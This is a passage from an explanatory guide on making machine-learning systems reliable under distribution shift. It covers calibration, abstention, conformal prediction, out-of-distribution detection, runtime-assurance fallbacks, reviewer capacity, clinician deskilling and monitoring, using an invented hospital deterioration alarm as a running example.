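| Below 10% | 9,350 | 0.4% | 40 (0.4%) | almost none |
| 10% to 30% | 450 | 15% | 72 (16%) | 1 point |
| Above 30% | 200 | 60% | 88 (44%) | 16 points |

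The expected calibration error is only about 0.4 percentage points, because 93.5% of the scores fall in the lowest bin, where the alarm is accurate. But the alarm greatly overstates the highest risks, which are the ones a doctor is most likely to act on. A tester should therefore check the error in each bin as well as the average.

Developers can correct stated probabilities without retraining the model. A neural network computes a raw number for each possible answer and then converts them into probabilities. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the raw numbers by a constant T before the conversion, choosing the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Isotonic regression instead fits a rising curve that turns each old probability into a new one.

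This kind of correction suits the conditions in which the developer fitted it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration worsens under shift even when a model keeps part of its accuracy. In a test described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers fitted T on clear satellite images and then added cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrected probabilities can be worse than uncorrected ones under severe shifts.

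Methods designed for shift can do better. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), image models trained on photographs had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55% on sketches, and a method built for input shift often reduced it to below 15%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining error is still large for anyone relying on the models' confidence percentages.

### Disagreement among several models

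A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting points. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their predictions, and the spread among them is a second signal of uncertainty. For example, if all five networks give one patient a 50% risk but give another patient risks of 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%, the average is 50% for both patients, but the networks disagree only about the second.

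Researchers can measure this distinction with entropy, which is 0 bits when an answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a remainder that measures disagreement. For both patients, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. All of this comes from the average entropy of the individual predictions for the first patient, while about 0.5 bits comes from disagreement for the second. Researchers usually treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge.

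Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks learned from the same records. Five networks trained only on adults may agree about a child and all be wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that training on more data of the same kind can make this worse, because a narrower range of models fits the data and the networks disagree less, even on inputs unlike any they were trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* also tested ensembles on the cloudy satellite images and found that they only partly reduced the calibration error.

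### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

Abstention means that a system declines to answer and passes the case on. Usually, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the rule for choosing the threshold to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under this rule, if a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as passing a case on, the system should answer only when the chance of an error is below 1 in 20. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, since an overconfident model would answer too often.

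Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answered cases but leaves more cases unanswered. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that a network could answer 60% of ImageNet images with a 2% error rate, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this trade-off for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Gogulapati then compared several scores for deciding which images it should answer:

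| Rule | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 7.08% |
| Abstain when entropy is high | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| Combine confidence, entropy and distance from familiar images | 80.61% | 2.21% |
| Perfect ranking (a theoretical ideal) | 92.92% | 0% |

With the entropy rule, the network declined to classify 1,518 images. It would have misclassified about 534 of them and got the other 984 right, so nearly two-thirds did not need a second look. Adding the distance signal made the rule more complicated and slightly worse.

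Gogulapati set a limit of 5% errors, and the observed rate is much lower because the threshold had to come with a statistical guarantee. The reasoning resembles the rule of three, which bounds the error rate at about 3/n after n error-free cases. But Gogulapati considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and trying many rules makes it more likely that one looks good by luck, so the bound rises to about 8.7/n. To certify a 5% limit, a rule had to accept at least 171 labelled images without an error, or more if it got some wrong. With 250 labelled images, the three-signal combination could not certify the limit. These results come from one network and one dataset, with no distribution shift in the images.

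Correcting a system's confidence scores barely helps it choose which cases to answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain that a correction which only stretches or squeezes the scores leaves the cases in the same order, so a system that answers the most confident 80% will answer the same cases as before. In their experiments, temperature scaling, a correction of this kind, clearly improved calibration but left selection almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved selection the most because averaging reordered the cases.

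As in the tests before release, the invented hospital should count missed deteriorations and false alarms separately among the cases the alarm scored. It should also check how many of the deteriorating patients received no score.

Declining uncertain cases also works less well when new data differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. The link between the detector's confidence and its correctness weakened, so declining the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors than an ideal rule would have.

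### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues credit Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering it in the 1990s, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Split conformal prediction, a fast version, uses separate cases for training and calibration. Suppose the invented hospital also has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay, and wants ranges that miss the actual length of stay at most 10% of the time.

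1. The developer trains the model on past patients and then freezes it.
2. The developer takes 999 other past patients and gives each a score, which is the difference in days between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. The developer sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 2.5 days.
4. For each new patient, the system returns every length of stay that lies within the cut-off. If the model predicts 6 days, the range is 3.5 to 8.5 days.

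The same steps work when the answers are categories. The score can then be 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the output is a set such as "pneumonia or heart failure". A large set means the model cannot separate the possibilities.

The guarantee follows from counting. The new patient's score, which is still unknown, and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 in total. If the 1,000 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. Leaving aside ties, it therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, with n calibration cases and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the calibration score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

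This argument holds for any model and any distribution of errors. A bad model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its ranges are wider. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 cases, the true coverage of any one cut-off will usually lie between about 88% and 92%.

Coverage can be 90% overall but much lower for one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new patients are on dialysis and their stays are much harder to predict. If the ranges contain the actual stay for 855 of the other 900 patients and 45 of the dialysis patients, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 95% for the other patients and only 45% for those on dialysis. The hospital can compute a separate cut-off for dialysis patients if it has enough past cases, which would widen their ranges. It cannot do this for every combination of age, illness and treatment. Tibshirani and colleagues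 note that exact coverage for nearly every kind of case, whatever the distribution of the data, is far too strong a requirement.

Coverage also does not measure whether a range is useful. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a range can become too wide to inform a decision, so the system still needs a way to abstain. A range of 1 to 40 days would very likely contain the right answer but would not help anyone plan bed use.

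### Two repairs for when conditions change

Shift breaks the guarantee because the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and tested ranges meant to achieve 90% coverage, both on ordinary cases and on a sample in which some kinds of case were more common. Average coverage was 90.2% on the ordinary cases and 82.2% on the shifted ones, so the error rate nearly doubled.

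They correct for this by weighting each calibration case by how common its kind is now, divided by how common it was in the calibration data. If patients over 80 made up 10% of the calibration data and are now 50% of arrivals, each older patient gets a weight of 5 and each younger one a weight of about 0.56. The developer then sorts the scores as before, but adds up weights instead of counting cases and stops at 90% of the total. The total includes the new case's own weight, which is placed beyond the largest score. If that weight is more than a tenth of the total, the range becomes infinitely wide, which is a form of abstention.

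Coverage in the experiment returned to 90.8% with the true weights. In practice, nobody knows the true weights, but a developer can estimate them by training a second model to tell old cases from new ones and calculating the weights from its probabilities. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

Weighting makes the calibration data less informative, because a few cases carry much of the weight. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with older patients, 1,000 calibration cases would count as only about 360, so coverage would vary more from one calibration set to another.

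*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out two conditions for weighting. The relation between a case and its correct answer must stay the same, so weighting can correct for an input shift but not for concept drift. New cases must also fall within the range of the calibration cases. Data from adult patients, for example, cannot be reweighted to represent children. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that a separate extension exists for prevalence shift.

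Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach and adjust the error allowance after every outcome. Let α be the error rate that the user wants, α(t) the allowance that the system uses for case t, and err(t) equal to 1 if the range missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it. The update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.009, which makes the next range wider. A hit raises it by 0.001, which makes the next range slightly narrower. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the allowance settles only when about 10% of the ranges miss.

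The long-run guarantee holds however the data change. If the allowance falls below zero, the system returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so the allowance rises again. If it goes above 1, the system returns no answer and must miss, so the allowance falls. Because the allowance stays between −0.01 and 1.01, the steps up and down must nearly cancel. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 91/T in this example, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

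But this guarantee applies to the long-run average, so it does not ensure 90% coverage for any particular patient, day or crisis. The system could miss many times in a row during a market crash and make up for it with needlessly wide ranges in calmer months. Lowering the allowance from 0.10 to 0.01 takes ten consecutive misses, and the damage may be done by then. Even a useless system that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would satisfy the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage will be close to the target most of the time if the shift is small, but this result requires further assumptions about how the data change.

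Their experiments suggest that the method does better in practice than the worst case allows. The adaptive ranges did well when predicting the size of daily price swings for all 12 stocks tested. Ranges with a fixed allowance clearly failed on four, including those for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers also reconstructed the 2020 US election night, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties as results came in from east to west. The coverage of the fixed ranges dropped at each change of time zone, while that of the adaptive ranges stayed near 90%. However, the results depended on the choice of score. When the researchers stopped dividing the errors in the stock data by the expected size of the swing, even the adaptive coverage moved much further from its target.

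A larger step size γ makes the system respond faster to a shift but also makes the ranges jump between too wide and too narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts to shifts of unknown size and has guarantees over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the response by also revising how the system uses its earlier errors, and keeps the long-run guarantee.

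Which repair is practical often depends on how soon the correct answers are known. The original adaptive method needs the correct answer to each case before the next one arrives. A trader has that answer within a day, but a lender may wait years for it. Weighting needs only the new inputs, so the lender could use it at once, but would have to assume that borrowers with the same finances still repay as they used to.

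### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to check the input before trusting the answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating limits. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. Simple rules can catch some violations of the limits, such as a location outside Europe, but they cannot find gaps in what the model has learned.

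Detectors give each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks and flag those above a threshold. Li and colleagues examine the main families and argue that each measures something other than whether the input came from a different source:

| Family | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based | Whether the model is unsure which answer to give | Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, and strange ones can get a confident answer |
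| Feature-based | How far the input lies from training cases in the network's internal representation | The network may never have learned the features that would set the input apart |
| Ensembles | Whether several models disagree | The models can agree on a strange input, especially after training on a lot of data |
| Outlier exposure | Whether the model is unsure, after training to be unsure on a set of unfamiliar examples | New inputs may not resemble those examples |
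| Generative models | How probable the input is under a model of the training data | A more accurate model of familiar data can be worse at spotting unfamiliar data |

In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Nothing in its training required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and a feature-based detector did barely better than chance, ranking an unfamiliar input as stranger than a familiar one 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537).

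They also tested output-based detectors on 14 image models. When the threshold let through 95% of familiar images, it also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Outlier exposure improved most detection results, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still had a correct label. A hospital model trained with outlier exposure could similarly lose accuracy on scans from a new machine.

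Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's wrong answers it stops. A model may handle some inputs unlike its training data well and fail on familiar ones, so a monitor that scores highly at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-guided aircraft landing, distinguishes between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs on which the model is not accurate enough.

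Guérin and colleagues are right about how to judge a monitor, but developers can measure how well it catches errors only on cases with known answers, and they have few or none of these for truly new conditions. Flagging unfamiliar inputs is still reasonable there, because a model's accuracy on the original tests is a poor guide to its accuracy on those inputs, but people will have to review many answers that turn out to be correct.

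### How detectors cope with shifts they were not tuned for

A detector can do well on the kind of shift its developers had in mind and fail on another. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detectors on tissue images, surgical videos and brain scans, after tuning their settings on shifts fairly close to the training data, such as a different type of operation. One detector, ViM, had an AUROC of 0.81 on such shifts in the surgical videos. It scored only 0.55 on images from entirely different fields, including eye surgery, although these images should have been easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

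The best detector in the study had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the close shifts, but its developers' method for setting it up requires examples of unfamiliar images. Its AUROC dropped to 0.65 on videos from the same kind of operation with surgical smoke visible. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the smoke often did not cover the instruments the model had to identify.

The simplest detector, which uses the probability of the most likely answer, averaged 0.53 on the close shifts. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, it also passed about 92% of unfamiliar ones. The surgical model was sometimes more confident on unfamiliar instruments than on familiar ones. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image as a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments it had never seen in training. Abstaining at low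 confidence would not have caught these errors.

Similar problems arise with everyday images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they had been trained. No detector was best for every version. Detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to that of the standard version, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further, so a developer who retrains a model to make it more accurate may make its detector less effective.

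In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors of unfamiliar images across 17 datasets, using models that match images to written labels. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, each detector also accepted more than 80% of unfamiliar ones on at least one dataset. Some detectors measure how strongly an image matches its best label, and others measure how far that label stands out from the rest. Which signal is informative depends on the images, so the researchers built a detector that flags an image if any of several signals looks unusual. For one widely used method, this cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%. Combining signals helped here but not in Gogulapati's experiment, where the task was to find errors on familiar images.

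The problem extends beyond images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors for systems that learn to act by trial and error, and found that a detector suited to one kind of fault, such as a stuck motor, tended to miss others. In *MOOD* (2026), a study of models that predict the properties of materials, no detector averaged an AUROC above 0.55, whereas detectors on standard image tests commonly exceed 0.85. A published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a hospital's own data. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result across datasets as well as the average, and retesting the detector whenever the data or the underlying model changes.

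## Designing the fallback

An AI system that can detect uncertain cases still needs a fallback to handle them. The fallback also takes over when the system fails or someone switches it off. Designers have four basic options, which they can combine. For example, a car can slow down first and stop later.

| Fallback | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A factory robot freezes; a stock exchange halts trading | Stopping can itself cause harm |
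| Continue with reduced function | A car drives more slowly in fog; the hospital alarm scores only patients with recent measurements | Someone has to know which functions still work |
| Switch to a simpler system | A ward goes back to the National Early Warning Score | The simpler system performs worse and may use the same faulty data |
| Hand over to a person | A doctor reviews the cases the alarm is unsure about | People need time, information and practice |

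Stopping works well if the stopped system does no harm. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a car can stop in a safe place, but an ordinary aeroplane has to keep flying, so its safe state may be to fly in circles. Even a car can hurt someone while stopping, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023 when it dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Switching off the hypothetical hospital alarm is safe only if nurses still check patients by other means. If the hospital cut back its rounds when it introduced the alarm, patients could go unmonitored.

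The time available also limits the choice of fallback. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to a cockpit warning or to the instructor's radio calls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which F-16s had carried since 2014, then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Handing control to a person would have been useless in those seconds. The hospital alarm, by contrast, predicts deterioration up to 24 hours ahead, which usually gives a nurse time to examine the patient.

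A fallback must also keep working when the main system fails. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate computers, or even separately written programs, can share design faults, and that such faults are common in systems that learn from data. It favours backups that use different methods or sensors. If the alarm's model had gone out of date, the National Early Warning Score would be a reasonable fallback because it is a fixed points table. But the score also needs breathing rates, so it would be a poor fallback if the feed that supplies them had failed. A nurse can count breaths at the bedside without the feed.

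### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance switches control to a simpler system early enough for that system to prevent harm. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, handles normal operation. Engineers focus on verifying a monitor and a much simpler backup controller.

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *S3A* (2012) describes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar principle in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

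A typical cycle, which the computer repeats many times, runs as follows:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the system by the next check.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller, starting from there, could still keep the system safe.
4. If it could, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible.
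5. The complex controller regains control once the system meets a release condition.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the central test as working out what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the backup controller then took over. This is stricter than checking whether anything has gone wrong yet. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

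With invented numbers, suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × braking rate) = 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The monitor checks every half-second, during which the car travels 10 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the wall, waiting for the next check would leave 30 metres, so the complex controller keeps driving. At 30 metres, waiting would leave only 20, so the backup controller brakes at once and stops the car 5 metres from the wall.

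ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies this design to drones. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. It allows several backup controllers, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of no-fly zones. These can conflict, so the decision logic may have to let a drone enter a no-fly zone to keep it from hitting the ground. The second version also allows designs that adjust the complex controller's commands instead of replacing them.

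Developers can change the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, which is an important advantage for systems that learn. Retraining a model normally weakens the evidence from earlier tests, but here the safety argument rests on the monitor and the backup, which have not changed. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

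The argument also depends on the monitor and backup running correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* therefore puts the monitor and backup on a separate processor. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance if the system checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it. When the backup fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last one that passed.

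### Switching late, switching repeatedly and using the wrong boundary

A monitor can switch too late because its information is old. If the sensor readings in the car example arrive half a second late, the car is 10 metres closer to the wall than the monitor calculates. The backup starts braking 20 metres from the wall instead of 30, and the car hits the wall at about 32 km/h. Engineers can add a buffer so that the backup takes over earlier, but a larger buffer causes more needless interventions.

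The designers of Auto GCAS measured how early the system could intervene without bothering pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They had good reason to be careful, since one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Their requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues suggest putting protection ahead of avoiding unnecessary interventions, because a needless reopening does little harm and a missed person may get hurt.

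Control can also switch back and forth repeatedly. Once the backup has slowed the car enough to be safe, the monitor may return control to the complex controller, which speeds up and triggers the backup again. This can wear out parts and jolt passengers. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and other systems stay in backup until a person resets them. Another solution is to change each command only as much as safety requires, which gives smoother control but takes more computing power.

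The most serious error is a wrong boundary, because the monitor may then show no problem until recovery is impossible. Suppose the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, so it now needs 50 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road will not trigger braking until the car is 30 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 45 km/h. Distribution shift can therefore cause a verified fallback to fail, as it can a learned model, because the proof covers only the conditions engineers included. They can plan for the worst plausible braking, but the car will then brake earlier than it needs to on every dry day.

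Runtime assurance also needs a boundary that someone can calculate. Engineers can calculate when a car must brake to avoid hitting a wall, but no equation gives the last moment at which doctors can save a patient. A hospital can use a cruder boundary, such as requiring a nurse to see any patient whose breathing rate passes a fixed limit, whatever the alarm's score. This would catch some of the patients the alarm misses, but nobody could prove that help would come in time.

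### When referrals exceed reviewers' capacity

Suppose the hypothetical alarm handles 1,000 cases a day and refers the 5% with uncertain predictions to doctors, who can review 60 a day. Referrals would average 50 a day, but even in stable conditions, chance variation would push them above 60 on about one day in 15.

If a distribution shift raises the share of referrals to 20%, the alarm sends 200 cases a day. The doctors still review 60, so the backlog grows by 140 a day and reaches 700 cases after five days. If referrals then return to 50 a day, the doctors can work through only 10 of the waiting cases each day and need 70 days to clear the backlog.

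Many of these reviews would also come too late to be useful, because the alarm predicts what will happen within 24 hours. If cases arrive evenly and doctors take them in order, a patient referred about ten hours after the rise will wait a full day, and those referred later in the surge will wait longer. Working faster would not help much either. If a careful review takes ten minutes, doctors who do 200 reviews in the time meant for 60 will have three minutes for each.

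The hospital has to decide beforehand what to give up. It could call in more doctors, but it would need more than three times as many. It could make the alarm refer fewer cases, but then the alarm would decide low-confidence cases at a time when its confidence is least reliable. It seems better for doctors to see the patients with the most worrying signs first while nurses use the simpler National Early Warning Score for the rest, provided the nurses have time.

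Borrowing staff from elsewhere may not help, because a shared cause can overload many reviewers at once. Robotaxi operators had this problem during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, when many cars sent requests for remote help at the same time. An epidemic could similarly overwhelm every hospital in a region.

### Whether people lose skills they no longer use

Even with enough reviewers, the fallback works only if they can still do the task without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

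*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

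Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%, although chance could explain that difference.

The study was observational, so other changes that winter may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that heavier workloads could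 have left doctors rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill within three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped test the workload explanation. They found no fall in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a fall. A change of habit would still harm patients when the AI failed, but doctors could probably reverse it faster than a loss of skill.

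A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
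|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

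A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the Polish design in this respect. It followed doctors at one centre who worked both with and without AI for three years. Across 4,712 examinations, their detection rate without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

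In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same data. The doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and Henry and East suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and consider unmeasured differences between the patients a likelier explanation. Whether AI distracts doctors while it is on is a separate question from whether they lose skill.

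In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. A hospital therefore has no good basis for expecting a 6-point drop among its own staff or for assuming that their skills are intact, so it has to measure them.

### Rehearsing the fallback

In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of performance with and without AI. The hospital should start recording performance before it introduces the system, because otherwise it will have no baseline for detecting a later loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate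 from 30% to 25%, the hospital would need about 1,250 examinations before the change and as many after it.

Staff also have to know when to switch and who decides. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that AI systems should gain more independence only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. For the invented hospital, the plan might look like this:

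| Signal | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No new breathing rates for 30 minutes | Nurses take measurements by hand and calculate the National Early Warning Score | Nurse in charge of the ward |
| More than 60 referrals in a day | Doctors see the most worrying cases first; nurses use the score for the rest | Senior doctor on duty |
| Several missed deteriorations in one day | The hospital switches the alarm off and investigates | Duty manager |

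The first drill could take place on one ward during the day. The organiser hides the alarm's output from the nurses but lets an observer see it, so that the observer can step in if the nurses miss a patient in danger. The observer also records how long the nurses take to calculate every patient's score by hand. Later drills should include a night and a change of staff, and last long enough for people to get tired. In another drill, the organiser could send the doctors 200 made-up referrals to see whether they follow the plan for a surge.

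The drill should also cover the return to normal. Staff first check that the original fault is gone, then run the alarm in shadow deployment while they keep working by hand. They also need a rule for handling the waiting cases, since some patients will need a new assessment and others will have gone home.

A short drill is better at testing these arrangements than at measuring skill. The whole hospital has only about 20 deteriorations a day, so estimating what share of them nurses catch without the alarm would take many days of drills. But a single night can reveal that newer nurses have never calculated the score by hand, or that nobody on duty has permission to switch the alarm off.

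## Monitoring a system in use

The invented hospital's fallback plan starts with a signal, such as several missed deteriorations in one day, so somebody has to watch for it. Monitoring means collecting such signals while a system runs and comparing them with what its owner expected. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works on the subject, including 36 from outside the academic literature. They report that teams use changes in a system's inputs and outputs as stand-ins for its accuracy.

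### What to watch

A hospital can watch four things, and the earliest signals are the least certain evidence of harm:

| Signal | When it arrives | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages | At once | Different patients, or a fault in the data feed | Any change in what the inputs imply |
| Outputs, such as alarms per day | At once | Sicker patients, or a faulty model | Errors that leave the number of alarms the same |
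| Overrides, such as alarms that nurses dismiss | Minutes to days | Worse alarms, or busier nurses | Errors that the nurses make too |
| Outcomes, such as transfers to intensive care | After the outcome delay | More errors, or a change in treatment | Problems in groups with few cases |

Some input signals need little interpretation. If breathing rates stop arriving from one ward, something has broken, and a technician can fix it before anyone knows what happened to the patients. Outputs are harder to interpret. The alarm flags 65 patients on an average day, and random variation alone would usually give between about 50 and 80. A day with 120 flags is unusual, but the cause could be an epidemic or a laboratory that has started reporting in different units.

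Outcomes are the best evidence, but they can mislead when the alarm helps prevent them. Suppose nurses respond to the 16 correct alarms each day and prevent half of those deteriorations. The hospital then records 8 deteriorations that the alarm caught and 4 that it missed, so the measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 67% although the model has not changed. The hospital should therefore take its baseline from a period when nurses were already responding to the alarm, rather than from the shadow deployment. The calculations below assume this baseline is still 80%, with 20 recorded deteriorations a day.

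### Measuring change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of cases has moved. It is the most widely used measure of this kind in credit risk, according to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. The user sorts cases into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's share of the original data (e, for expected) with its share now (a, for actual):

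PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

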